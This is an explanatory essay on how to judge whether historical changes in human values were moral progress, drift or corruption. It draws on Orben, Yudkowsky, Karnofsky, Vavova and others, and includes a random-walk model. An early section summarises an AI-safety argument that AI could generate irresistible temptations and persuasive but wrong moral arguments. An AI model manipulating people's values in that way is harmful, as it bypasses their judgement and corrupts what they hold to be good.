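# Judging whether past changes in human values were progress, drift or corruption

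## The claim that past changes in values did no harm

A value change is a lasting change in what a population holds to be good, right or important. It can happen because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people never adopted their views. Printing, broadcasting and contact between cultures are among the causes people cite most often, and a common view is that all three changed human values without ruining them. The people who hold this view learned their values in the world those changes produced, so whether they are entitled to it is a question mainly for moral philosophy, but also for history and psychology.

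At its strongest the claim goes as follows. People have met the printed book, the radio, the television set, and foreigners with other gods and other marriage rules. Each time some contemporaries predicted ruin. Values did change, in places beyond recognition, and afterwards people still raised children, kept promises and argued about right and wrong. Hardly anyone now wants the old values back. So human values can absorb a great deal of novelty, and whoever predicts that the next novelty will break them has a long run of failed predictions to explain. (The run is partly a matter of who was left to report it, since some societies did not survive contact.)

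### Where people use the claim

People mostly use the claim as a premise in arguments about something new. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 describes the popular version before attacking it. In this version, people once said that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work, yet the world thrived. The essay mentions that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

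In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, Wei Dai made the opposing case in 2018, in one of several posts of his listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. A machine-learning system learns from examples and works well on inputs that resemble them, but it can give confident nonsense on unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to fool it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to behave differently. People acquire their values in a narrow range of circumstances. If they gain great power very quickly, or enter a strange enough situation, those values may stop applying or give answers that are close to random. He also expected AI to produce temptations that parts of human motivation cannot resist, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He granted that new technologies would do some of this without AI, but he worried that AI would bring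 such technologies faster than people learn to handle them.

Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, gave the reply that history seems to support. He agreed that quick intuitive judgements would go badly wrong outside present circumstances, and on balance he accepted that persuasive wrong arguments probably exist. But he wrote that explicit human reasoning "has generalized well to environments far outside of the ancestral environment", meaning the conditions in which humans evolved. Cities, books and broadcasts are all far outside those conditions, though Shah did not name them.

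The reply is better evidence about reasoning than about values. We can check reasoning about bridges or vaccines by whether the bridge stands or the patient recovers. How we would check values is much less clear, and the claim that they "generalised well" needs such a check. Before Shah made the point about generalisation, Dai had suggested in the same exchange that explicit reasoning might lead to correct judgements only slowly, and perhaps only in a few people. He offered Nazism and cults as possible cases in which somebody had already found the weak spots. Another participant asked how a person's values could be mistaken at all if they are themselves the measure. Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought that some values are plainly less arbitrary than others. For example, a value with a deep justification is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

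In The Free Press' *There is no turning back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen credits the printing press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, then weighs against this the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and possibly the Wars of Religion. He concludes that anyone redoing world history would take the press "in a heartbeat". He therefore judges the press a net benefit while conceding that it did much harm, and he leaves open whether it damaged people's values.

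Cowen has also argued from how little people could foresee of printing's effects. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes him asking how well anyone predicted the final impact of the press, or of fire, and observing that going ahead with fire was good on net. As the post's title suggests, the objection is that being unable to foresee an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. Cowen's own account of recent history in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) weakens the precedent a little further. He says that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives without truly radical technological change. If so, their confidence that people cope with such change comes from reading history rather than from experience.

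### Why a fading alarm proves little

Research on recurrent alarms about technology supplies a broader version of the claim. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), begins with radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she likened their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Philosophers in ancient Greece had worried about writing, and critics in the eighteenth century about "reading mania". Concern about radio has practically disappeared, but comic books, television, video games and social media have each caused alarm since.

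In her paper, Orben argues that researchers treat each technology as if it had no predecessor, ask the same questions again, and produce usable answers too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it. By then the old one has become "an uneventful part of everyday life", though nobody has shown it to be harmless. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American think tank on technology policy, introduces the subject with talk of "fear mongers" who blamed society's ills on everything from books and bicycles to email. That description can make these worries sound like false alarms, but Orben expects that someone will sooner or later invent a seriously harmful technology, if nobody has yet, and she wants researchers to get better at spotting it.

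Alarm about a technology may therefore fade because people noticed that it did no harm, or because it did harm that they stopped counting as harm. People's attention may also move to the next device in either case.

Some of Orben's figures fit the second story well. In 1934 children reported spending about 10 hours a week with media. Fifty years later they spent 14 hours and 40 minutes a week on television alone, and by 2019 British children were online for 20.5 hours a week. Hours of use don't measure harm, but they were part of what worried people, and they rose while the worry about each older medium went away. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if radio dramas replaced their children's phones.

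The fading of an alarm is weak evidence that a technology was harmless. Suppose an alarm fades in 19 cases out of 20 when the technology was harmless, and in 18 out of 20 when it did harm that people got used to. Learning that an alarm has faded then multiplies the odds of harmlessness by 19/18, or about 1.06. These numbers are invented, but any pair so close together gives a similar result. We can learn much from the end of a complaint only if familiarity would not have ended it. Preston also reported disturbed sleep and poor general health, and parents who got used to radio still minded whether their children were ill. The lack of complaints since then is therefore modest evidence against her on those points, but hardly any evidence about what children came to admire.

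algon33 defends the second story outright. Books did make people worse at reciting epics from memory, the essay argues, coffee shops did breed revolutionaries, and machines did put textile workers out of work. The alarmists exaggerated the scale and missed the benefits, which the essay judges to outweigh the losses. It then points out that this is a present-day judgement. People of earlier times would probably find modern lives impoverished, with so little shared singing and recited verse, and with children who no longer roam alone.

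The essay gives no data for most of this, including its sweeping claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Its selection of past warnings also favours its thesis. Still, the argument needs only one case in which a prediction came true as the people who made it meant it, and hardly anybody now minds the result. The decline of memorisation is probably such a case.

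### Values, behaviour and beliefs

Several of these examples are not in themselves changes in values. When a legislature makes divorce easier, more couples divorce, but this may show only that they can now more easily do what they already wanted. Values have changed when people stop thinking divorce is shameful. A change in factual beliefs can also be mistaken for a change in values. A village that stops hanging witches because it no longer believes in witchcraft has corrected a mistake about causes, but it may be as ready as before to hang anyone who kills a neighbour's child. Much of the research Orben reviews concerns aggression, anxiety or time use, so even if radio did no harm in those areas, the question about values would remain open.

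Where values really have changed, four terms help to describe what happened.

- Moral progress is a value change that makes a population's values better, and not merely different. The usual example is the spread of the conviction that nobody may own another person.
- Drift is value change whose causes have no tendency to make values either better or worse. Imagine a people living in two valleys. In one, an epidemic happens to kill the elders who preached thrift, and three generations later its inhabitants prize hospitality above everything; in the other, thrift still comes first.
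- Corruption is value change for the worse, or value change produced by a process that bypasses or damages people's judgement. A government that jams every foreign station and repeats one slander until listeners despise a neighbouring people is guilty on both counts.
- Value collapse is the loss of a population's working values without others that can guide its life. The young reject the elders' rules about marriage, land and debt, and have nothing else by which to settle a quarrel.

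The terms overlap because some describe the result of a change and others describe how it came about. Drift can lead to better values by luck. A drug in the water supply that made everyone more generous would improve people's values, but it would still count as corruption under the second half of the definition.

The usual evidence that past changes in values did no harm shows only that society didn't collapse. People went on raising children and keeping promises, so they still had values they could live by. But a population whose values had drifted, or which decades of propaganda had corrupted, could do the same. To show that the changes did no harm, someone has to compare the new values with the old and find them no worse.

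### The standpoint problem

That comparison runs into the standpoint problem, the difficulty that a value change helps to form the standards by which people later judge it. As an argument:

1. To call a value change harmless, or an improvement, a person must measure the resulting values against some standard.
2. The standards that people today reach for are mostly values they now hold, and past changes such as the spread of printing helped to form those values.
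3. A standard that a change helped to form will tend to approve of what the change produced, whether the change made values better or worse.
4. A verdict that would probably have been the same in either case is little or no evidence about which case is the true one.
5. So the approval of a past change by present values is, taken alone, little or no evidence that the change did no harm.

The second premise is truer of some values than of others. Printing may have greatly influenced how much people value private reading and forming their own opinion of scripture, but it had very little influence on their dislike of hunger. The argument is strongest for values closely tied to the change and may hardly apply to others, so it matters a great deal which standard a judge picks.

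The third premise includes the word "tend" because there are exceptions. Some pupils of colonial schools later condemned colonial rule using political principles they had learned there. But when people approve of a change by standards that the change itself shaped, their approval is weak evidence that it was an improvement. Even a random walk, in which chance sets the direction of each step, looks from its end point like an approach to that point.

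Orben reports a related practical problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Collingridge argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, society has arranged itself around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek have extended this idea from institutions to values.

The same argument applies to anyone who says that past changes made values worse, because they also judge by a standard that has a history. Critics who complain that television destroyed the ability to read complex works, for example, treat reading long and difficult books as a good. People learned to see it that way in a culture that writing and printing had made. Greek philosophers feared what writing would do to society, and eighteenth-century critics thought that novels led the young into immorality, yet parents now worry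 that their children read too few novels. The critics of television have therefore shown only that it did badly by the standards of print. They could judge instead by the values of a society without writing, but earlier changes formed those values too, and being older does not make a standard sounder.

The argument also does not show that any past change was bad. It is about how much present approval counts as evidence, and losing a reason to believe that printing did no harm is not a reason to believe that it did harm. Similarly, a pupil who gives herself full marks on an exam may deserve them, but someone has to check her answers against a key she did not write to find out.

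## Checking that the verdict is more than a preference for our own values

One way to test a claim that a past value change was progress is to ask whether the person making it would have said the same if values had changed at random. Similarly, if a pupil marks her own work and gives herself full marks, we can ask whether she would have done so even if her answers were wrong.

### Why a random walk looks like progress

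In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky revisits his dialogue between two invented characters. Obert believes in moral progress and points to free speech, democracy, street protests against wars and the end of slavery. Subhan, who thinks morality is a matter of what people want, answers that anyone who measures progress by closeness to present values will see steady progress even if values have followed a random walk.

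A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a population has n values, each scored from −1 (strong disapproval) to +1 (strong approval). In every generation, each value changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance s², so s is the typical size of a step. All the steps are independent. The judge lives in generation T and shares its values. We want to calculate how far her values are from those of an earlier generation t.

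Take one value first. The difference between its position in generation t and its position in generation T is the sum of the T − t steps in between. Because the steps are independent and average zero, their variances add up, and the expected squared difference is s²·(T − t). Adding this up over all n values gives the expected squared distance:

n·s²·(T − t)

This falls by the same amount in every generation and reaches zero when t = T, which is where the judge stands.

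The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses 26 values in his own version of the model. With that many values and steps of 0.05 per generation over 40 generations, or about a thousand years, the expected squared distance at the start is 26 × 0.0025 × 40 = 2.6. The root-mean-square distance is the square root of that, 1.61. A single value typically ends up only about 0.32 from where it began, so we can ignore the ends of the scale if the values start near the middle.

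| Generation | Distance from the last generation's values | Distance from the first generation's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.61 |

To the judge in generation 40, the past thousand years look like improvement. The improvement also seems to speed up, since half of the distance to her generation's values closes in the last ten generations, so she may conclude that something special happened in the past 250 years. These figures are averages over many possible histories, and a single history is less steady. In the early generations, about one step in three takes the population further from where it will end up, and she would see those steps as setbacks.

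The same drift looks like a steady decline to a judge with the first generation's values, as the last column shows. A judge from generation 20 would see improvement up to his own time and decline after it.

Values that changed in a real direction would also grow closer to the judge's own over time. If each value moved by a fixed amount m per generation on top of its random steps, the expected squared distance k generations ago would be n·(s²·k + m²·k²), which again shrinks to zero at the judge's own time. She would therefore find the past growing more like the present whether or not anything was guiding it, so this finding doesn't change the odds of progress.

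### Imagining better descendants

Yudkowsky considers the obvious reply that we don't think our own values are the best possible. He was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, so he could easily imagine a later civilisation that regards them as people and condemns his own for how it treated them. If we can imagine people who are morally wiser than we are, then by "better" we must mean more than "like us".

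He thinks this still doesn't show any progress. He compares it to charting the difference between past and present, seeing it shrink, and extending the line. The extended line would make the future less different from the present than the present is from itself. In the model, the distance from today's values is zero today, then rises, and is back at 0.81 ten generations from now. So a judge who expects improvement to continue because past values moved closer to hers is extending a trend that has to reverse.

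The chimpanzee example also fails the check from the start of this section. A population whose values had drifted for a thousand years would have open questions of its own, and its members could imagine wiser descendants who had settled them. We can learn something about what people mean by "better" from their ability to imagine such descendants, but we can't learn whether earlier changes were improvements.

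Another response is to define progress by something other than closeness to the present, such as people helping one another more. Yudkowsky objects by quoting the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that if everyone lived for others all the time, life would be like ants following each other in a circle. He also uses the philosopher G. E. Moore's point that even after someone has defined moral progress as more helping, we can sensibly ask whether more helping is always better. And if a person picks the definition because it sounds right today, she has picked one of the 26 values from the place where the walk ended. Yudkowsky leaves his readers with the challenge of showing that the changes had a direction and explaining how people who lacked a moral ideal came to have it.

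### Approving of particular changes

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky answers readers who raised the circularity objection. He had proposed that people try to make ethical choices that will look good in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress. The readers replied that later generations will simply have different views, and that calling the acceptance of homosexuality progress judges the past by today's standards.

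Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, raised a similar objection in the discussion of Karnofsky's post. He showed a graph of several simulated random walks, plotting each walk's distance from its own 10,000th step, and said that even if a society's morals changed entirely at random, the change would look like progress to us. He thought that norms change for reasons rather than at random, but that nobody had given good grounds for thinking those reasons systematically improve them. He was willing to defer to his future self, who would probably have learned and reflected more. He saw much less reason to defer to a future society, because over many decades a large population may come to favour whatever sounds good over what helps people to live well.

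Karnofsky replies that by moral progress he means the particular changes that his reader regards as progress, rather than whatever happens next. The reader might regard them as progress because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", someone who doubts that morality is objective but still cares what he would think after more reflection. He compares this to taste in art, which is subjective but which people can still meaningfully try to improve. He also told Kokotajlo that he had not claimed that today's society is better overall.

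Endorsing changes one at a time does not by itself remove the need for the check. In the model, each of the 26 values has moved from a setting the judge thinks wrong to the one she holds herself, so she will endorse all 26 changes even if she considers them separately.

Karnofsky allows that today may be worse in some respects, which the judge in the model could never say. A mixed verdict like this shows that a judge is not just repeating the majority view, but she may still be relying only on her own opinions. Suppose a woman disagrees with her contemporaries about five of the 26 values. She will see decline wherever the population has moved away from her views and progress in most other places, so her verdict will be mixed even though she has consulted nothing but her own opinions.

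Karnofsky's mention of better knowledge and reasoning is more useful. If a population gave up a prohibition because it learned that the supposed harm did not occur, we have a reason to call the change an improvement that we would lack if the prohibition had lapsed by chance. But that reason comes entirely from the discovery, and our endorsement of the change adds nothing to it. He says he has a deep disagreement with readers who see the acceptance of homosexuality as one more random change, and he doesn't try to persuade them. His reply shows, as he intended, that "progress" can mean more than the passage of time, but it gives us no way to tell which past changes were progress.

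### Progress in some values and drift in others

Stuart Armstrong, in *For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates*, proposes that both stories are true, but of different values. In his clear cases of progress, people who used to be treated badly are now treated better. To show that this is more than a modern preference, he asks whether it would be better for someone not to be a slave if that person would benefit from freedom and society would lose nothing. He thinks almost everyone in history would have said yes, and that defenders of slavery mostly relied either on the false belief that some people were better off enslaved or on the benefits to others.

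Armstrong sees no such direction in other values. Many people of the past would be horrified at how rarely we see our second cousins, or at how meekly we let courts defend our honour. Cultures also strike different balances between honesty and tact, or pride and humility, and he sees no reason to think the balance is improving. He calls movement away from our own values "degeneration", but if that movement has no direction, it is drift.

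His question about slavery does better on the check than anything so far. If slavery had spread over the past three centuries instead of retreating, a judge who relied on his question would call the change a decline, even if she had grown up among slaveholders. Her verdict would depend on which way history had gone, as it should. This assumes that people on both sides of the change would give the same answer to his question.

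Much therefore depends on whether people in the past really would have agreed. A commenter pointed out that freeing a slave always means somebody loses the use of the slave, so a slaveholder could accept Armstrong's question as worded and still oppose every actual emancipation. The same commenter quoted a hymn of 1848 in which God made the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate, and "ordered their estate". Wei Dai argued that if there are no objective moral truths, then slaveholders gave more weight to their own welfare, and this was as much a basic value as family loyalty. He cited a secessionist from Mississippi who said that the state would rather see its white population burned on one pyre than living as equals with black people, which is hard to explain as a mistake about who benefits from what. Armstrong conceded that racism could be a basic value for some people.

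The objections leave him with a narrower but still useful claim, that most people, past and present, could agree that freed slaves were better off. They might not agree that this mattered more than the owners' losses, and a population's values changed when its answer to that question changed.

The two-part scheme can also make random change look like progress. In a purely random history, some of the 26 values will have moved in a direction that looks kind and others will have moved nowhere in particular. A judge who sorts them afterwards can call the first group progress and the rest drift, and still seem careful. Armstrong's scheme avoids this only because someone could apply its test for progress without knowing which values had changed. The test is whether anyone who knew all the facts would agree that the people concerned had benefited.

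### People who think that morality has declined

The judge in the model always approves of her own time, but real people often don't. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 177 poll questions about how other people's morality had changed, answered by 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. A majority reported decline on 84% of the questions, and the share of people who did so stayed about the same for seventy years. They also found 58 such questions answered by 354,120 people in 59 other countries, and a majority reported decline on 86% of those questions.

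They also ran their own surveys. In one, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before, 5.13 for the year of birth, 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20, and 4.27 for 2021. So people think the decline began around the time they were born, whenever that was. In Transparent Replications' *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024), an independent team repeated this survey and found the same pattern.

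Mastroianni and Gilbert think these people are wrong. They collected 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time of the survey, each asked by pollsters at least twice, ten or more years apart, between 1965 and 2020. The questions included whether the respondent had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. They suggest the illusion may arise because people focus more on bad news about strangers, while bad memories fade faster than good ones. In line with this, participants thought the people they knew personally had become better.

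Scott Alexander, in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, doubts that the polls can show that morality held steady. Most of them cover only about 2000 to 2015, and he found just one that began in the 1960s and three from the 1970s. The oldest is about whether people are afraid to walk alone at night near home. The share who said yes rose from 34% to 37%, while violent crime, by his figures, rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. He suggests that many people had moved to safer suburbs in the meantime. Agreement that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% in fifty years, yet this change counted as negligible under the psychologists' method.

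Alexander suspected, correctly, that "variance explained" makes large changes look small. Answers to a yes-or-no question vary so much between individuals in any one year that the year can never explain much of the variance. If agreement falls evenly from 45% to 30%, and the surveys are spread evenly over the period, the year explains 0.8% of the variance, which matches the figure he found for the trust question. On an evenly divided question, even 0.3% would allow a change of about nine percentage points. In Nautilus' *Is morality in decline*, Mastroianni says that about 90% of people report every year that others treated them with respect the day before, and that answers about trust have not changed either. The first finding is good evidence about everyday respect, but the claim about trust is hard to reconcile with a fall of 15 points.

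What people were judging matters more here than who is right about the trend. The surveys mostly concern conduct, such as whether people are kind, honest and helpful. Someone can think her neighbours behave worse than their parents did and still be sure her own generation is right about slavery. Mastroianni and Gilbert also left out questions on topics whose moral importance had changed over time, such as men holding doors for women, or differed a lot between people, such as going to church. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed many of the questions on which values had changed. On the remaining questions that reflect changed values, people tend to be less gloomy. Of those asked, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51% said so for people with physical disabilities and 50% for gay people.

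Alexander offers another explanation, in which he effectively judges the change by the first generation's values. An American born in 1940 learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage, working hard and avoiding drugs. By 2020, on his figures, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%, and marijuana use had risen from 4% to 49%. That is a decline by the standards of 1940, because people in 2020 were no longer trying to meet them. He makes the same point about the Roman historian Livy, whom Mastroianni and Gilbert quote lamenting the morals of his day. Livy may have had in mind customs such as a law that let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking. Alexander says that Livy would think modern Americans morally insane, and that they could only say the same of him.

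I would expect this to explain many complaints about sex and religion, but the survey of 387 people supports it only weakly.

If people judged by the values around them at birth, they should rate earlier generations lower as well as later ones. Compared with people living in the year the participants were born, participants rated people living twenty years after that 0.17 points lower, but they rated people living twenty years before it no lower. Alexander points to the slightly lower rating for forty years before birth, but a difference that small could easily be chance. People may know too little about the time before they were born to judge it, or ideas about kindness and honesty may change less than ideas about chastity.

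The assumption that people think well of their own age is therefore not generally true. They often judge their contemporaries' conduct harshly, even though many of them approve of particular changes in values. But the random-walk argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because someone who judges 2020 by the values of 1940 will find decline just as reliably as the judge in generation 40 finds progress.

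### The check as a procedure

Take the valley that lost its thrifty elders to an epidemic, and suppose that its hospitable inhabitants think they have improved on their great-grandparents.

1. Write down the verdict, the standard behind it, and when people came to hold that standard. Here the verdict is "progress", the standard is hospitality, and it has come first for three generations.
2. Imagine that chance had turned the change the other way and that the judge had grown up with the result. Suppose the epidemic had killed the most hospitable elders and spared the thrifty ones.
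3. Ask what verdict she would then have given. The inhabitants would now be congratulating themselves on their savings. If the answer is "progress" both times, give the actual verdict no weight, but don't count it as evidence of decline either.
4. Judge the actual history by the values that people held at its start. The great-grandparents would call their descendants wasteful. If only the choice of judge separates the two verdicts, set both aside.
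5. If the verdict is that some values improved and others drifted, write down the rule for sorting them before looking at which ones changed.
6. Keep any reason that would have been missing if the change had gone the other way. If fewer children in the valley go hungry because neighbours now share their food, that is such a reason, since the great-grandparents didn't want their children to go hungry either.

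## How independent a standard has to be

Something other than the epidemic taught people in the hospitable valley to care about hungry children, and a sceptic may ask why that cause deserves more trust than the epidemic does. The answer depends on what a standard is supposed to be independent of, and people who ask for an independent standard may mean any of three things.

- Independence from history: nothing in the human past, evolution included, explains why people accept the standard.
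- Independence from the change: people's acceptance of the standard doesn't depend on the change they are using it to judge.
- Independence from the winners: people's acceptance of the standard doesn't depend on the interests of those who gained by the change.

No standard can be independent of history, since people acquire all their standards somehow. Judging a change requires a standard that is independent of that change, and this is what "independent standard" means from here on. If the change had losers, independence from the winners also matters. The reasons for ranking these kinds of independence this way come from work on when the origin of a belief should make us doubt it.

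### When the origin of a belief is a reason for doubt

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) gives a common form with two premises. The first is that some cause explains the belief, and the second is that this cause is not a truth-tracking process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs because they are true. In the valley, the epidemic explains why people rank hospitality above thrift, and whom an epidemic kills does not depend on which values are right. So the ranking is unjustified unless the inhabitants have other grounds for it, though it may still be correct.

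Without some limit, arguments of this form would debunk nearly everything. Vavova (2016) looks for that limit in *Irrelevant Influences*, starting with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. His choice of university was an irrelevant influence, which Vavova defines as something that has influenced a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true.

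All our beliefs reflect some such influence, so this can't be enough to discredit them. Vavova uses an invented experiment to show what more is needed. You watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and go home convinced that it works. Then the experimenters write to say that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way. They won't tell you which half you were in. You now have evidence of a 50% chance that something distorted your judgement. You can't dismiss it by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you therefore escaped the priming, because that reasoning relies on the belief in question.

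From this she draws the principle that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, you should revise your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. "Independent" here means independent of the belief in doubt and of the arguments and evidence for it. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, at least one of them was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard rather than Oxford, where he had studied.

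Someone who approves of a past value change because she grew up with its results is in much the same position. She needs some reason, independent of the values in dispute, to think that her history gave her better values than a different history would have. She can face this difficulty without believing in moral facts, because Vavova also counts incoherence and violating one's own standards as mistakes.

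### Which kind of independence the task needs

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, raises this difficulty for whole cultures. He accepts moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, but he begins with the sceptics' case. Moral beliefs vary so much between cultures that growing up in a culture can't, in general, be a reliable way of learning moral truths. A person might answer that her own culture is the exception, and point to its enlightened views. But to the extent that she got those views from the culture, she is using its products to vouch for it, and Huemer writes that "this sort of bootstrapping reasoning seems illegitimate". (His own way out is an argument from long-run historical trends.)

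Huemer asks for a reason independent of all our moral beliefs. That makes sense when the reliability of moral belief in general is in question, but nobody could judge a value change that way, because any view about what makes values better or worse is itself a moral belief. Vavova's principle requires us to set aside only the beliefs that the change has put in doubt and any that depend on them. For printing, those are the values people hold because of printing, so the standard has to be independent only of the change itself.

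A standard can be rigged even if the change it is used to judge didn't produce it. Suppose a warlike people conquers its neighbours and imposes its customs on them. The conquerors had admired victory in battle for centuries, so the conquest didn't give them that standard, and by that standard the result is excellent. Cofnas remarks that powerful people have often promoted a supposed duty to respect social hierarchies, and that when groups compete to spread the moral beliefs that suit them, the outcome depends on who has more influence. But he thinks self-interest also drove much of the resistance to oppression. If we rejected every standard that benefits somebody, we would have to reject the complaints of the oppressed. We need only ask whether people who lost by the change could accept the standard too.

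### Standards that change while people use them

While a change is under way, it is especially hard to separate it from the standards people use to judge it. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek extend Collingridge's point about established technologies to the values people use to evaluate them. Early on, nobody knows how a technology will alter those values. By the time this becomes clearer, the technology is hard to guide in a better direction.

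They reject two existing responses. They think scenarios of future morality are too speculative to be reliable, and that treating a new technology as a regulated experiment on society gives up on anticipating its effects. Instead, they studied online discussions of Google Glass to see how people described the value of privacy when they encountered a new device.

Google introduced Glass, a headset with a camera and an internet connection, in 2013. Van de Poel and Kudina write in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022) that the company thought of privacy as wearers' control over their own data. But people near a wearer couldn't tell whether the headset was filming them, for example on a date or in a gym locker room. Some talked of the end of privacy. People also began to describe privacy in other terms, such as the courtesy of strangers leaving one another alone in public.

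Kudina and Verbeek judge from within, following the existing standard as people try to apply it to the headset and bringing in no outside one. Their method produces evidence from a known date. A comment written in 2013 shows what somebody expected of privacy before the headset had much time to change those expectations, and we have very few comparable records from ordinary readers in the 1460s. The study shows how the meaning of privacy changed, but we would need something more to judge whether it changed for the better.

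Van de Poel and Kudina come closer to a test. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as tools for evaluating situations. People carry values over from earlier experience and test them as hypotheses in new cases. A technology can create a situation that feels wrong before anyone can say why. People then apply their existing values to it, and may reinterpret a value for that one case, revise it for general use, or arrive at a new one. Van de Poel and Kudina give the "right to be forgotten" as an example of revision. Once the internet kept old information available, a person who had served a sentence long ago might not find work because the conviction came up first in a search. In 2014, Europe recognized a right to demand the removal of such material.

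On this account, a value change is a reasonable response to a new problem if the new value resolves a difficulty the old one could not. The paper mainly aims to explain value change and leaves this test implicit, but it argues that success depends largely on the external world rather than on what people believe.

Van de Poel and Kudina accept that people also use their values to judge whether the difficulty has gone, and that those values may change in the process. This is the weak point, because after years of propaganda a population may feel no unease about how it treats a minority. The paper's simplest example has the same problem. Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread, and Jane reflects on what justice requires and concludes on her own that she may take three because she is hungrier, though Van de Poel and Kudina concede that it would make sense to involve Bob.

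The test is safer if we describe the difficulty as people saw it before their values changed, and ask those who suffered from it whether it has gone away. The former prisoner knows whether he can find work now, regardless of what he thinks about a right to be forgotten.

### Four checks on a proposed standard

These questions can show whether a standard is independent enough to use.

1. Was it in use before the change? Laws, laments and sermons with dates on them are the best evidence.
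2. Do people hold it where the change did not reach? If they do, people can come to hold it without the change.
3. Would we hold it if the change had not happened? Vavova points out a snag in questions of this type, which is that without some causes the believer would never have existed. Without printing, probably nobody now alive would have been born. So we have to ask about whoever would be living in our place, and look for something other than the change that would have led them to the standard.
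4. Do those who lost by the change accept it? Testimony from the time is better than testimony from their grandchildren, who may have adaptive preferences, meaning preferences formed by adjusting to limited options or to pressure.

One example is judging printing, which spread through Europe from the 1450s, by the standard that fewer children should die. In the Book of Jeremiah, written some two thousand years before the press, Rachel weeps for her lost children and refuses comfort. But Greeks and Romans also abandoned unwanted newborns, so we can be certain only that parents have long wanted the children they were raising to live. That is enough for the standard to work, because if fewer children die across a whole population, parents everywhere get what they wanted for their own children, even if nobody cares about strangers' children.

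For places without presses, *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes research by Oliver Curry and colleagues which found that norms of caring for one's offspring are extremely widespread across cultures. The post also warns that most writers on moral progress come from rich Western countries and may overestimate how widely others share their judgements, but this norm seems a safe case. The third question also has a clear answer, because printing plays no part in the evolutionary explanation Huemer mentions, that ancestors who felt bound to care for their children left more surviving offspring. And a copyist whom the press put out of work would not have wanted more children to die. The standard therefore passes all four checks, even though it came from natural selection and is not independent of history at all.

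A fall in child deaths is evidence of what printing did for children's health, but books could have spread useful medical knowledge while making readers' values worse. To judge a value change by this standard, we would have to show that the new values themselves helped keep children alive.

Free inquiry does less well as an independent standard. It was certainly in use before printing, but only by a few people and within limits. In Plato's account, Socrates told the court that he would not give up questioning people even to save his life, and scholars in medieval universities argued both sides of set questions as part of their training. But Athens put Socrates to death, and in 1277 the bishop of Paris banned 219 propositions that university teachers might otherwise have discussed. Hardly anyone thought that everyone should read scripture and make up their own mind.

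Something like free inquiry existed in the Mughal empire, which made almost no use of the printing press. In the 1570s the emperor Akbar had scholars of different religions debate in front of him. It is uncertain whether we would prize free inquiry without printing. Some scholars surely would, but it is much less clear that whole populations would. Modern surveys can't help much with this question, since nearly every society they cover has printed books.

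Many people who lost out because of printing also rejected the standard. Church authorities lost control over what people read, and in 1559 the papacy issued a list of forbidden books. We shouldn't give this rejection too much weight, because it suited their interests, just as a slaveholder's rejection of freedom suits his. Acceptance by people who lost out is better evidence than their refusal, because it goes against their interests. Still, a defender of printing who relies on everyone's right to inquire freely is using a standard that printing probably helped to establish. She would do better to rely on the older and narrower ideal of learned argument.

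### Old standards with new weights

A standard can pass the check on age and still mislead, because people may have changed how much weight they give it. Van de Poel and Kudina cite research suggesting that during the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety at first became more important to people relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare, and that this shift later partly reversed. Health was already an old value, so only its weight had changed. A value's meaning can also change. Hopster (2022) observes in *Future value change* that privacy went from a physical notion to an informational one.

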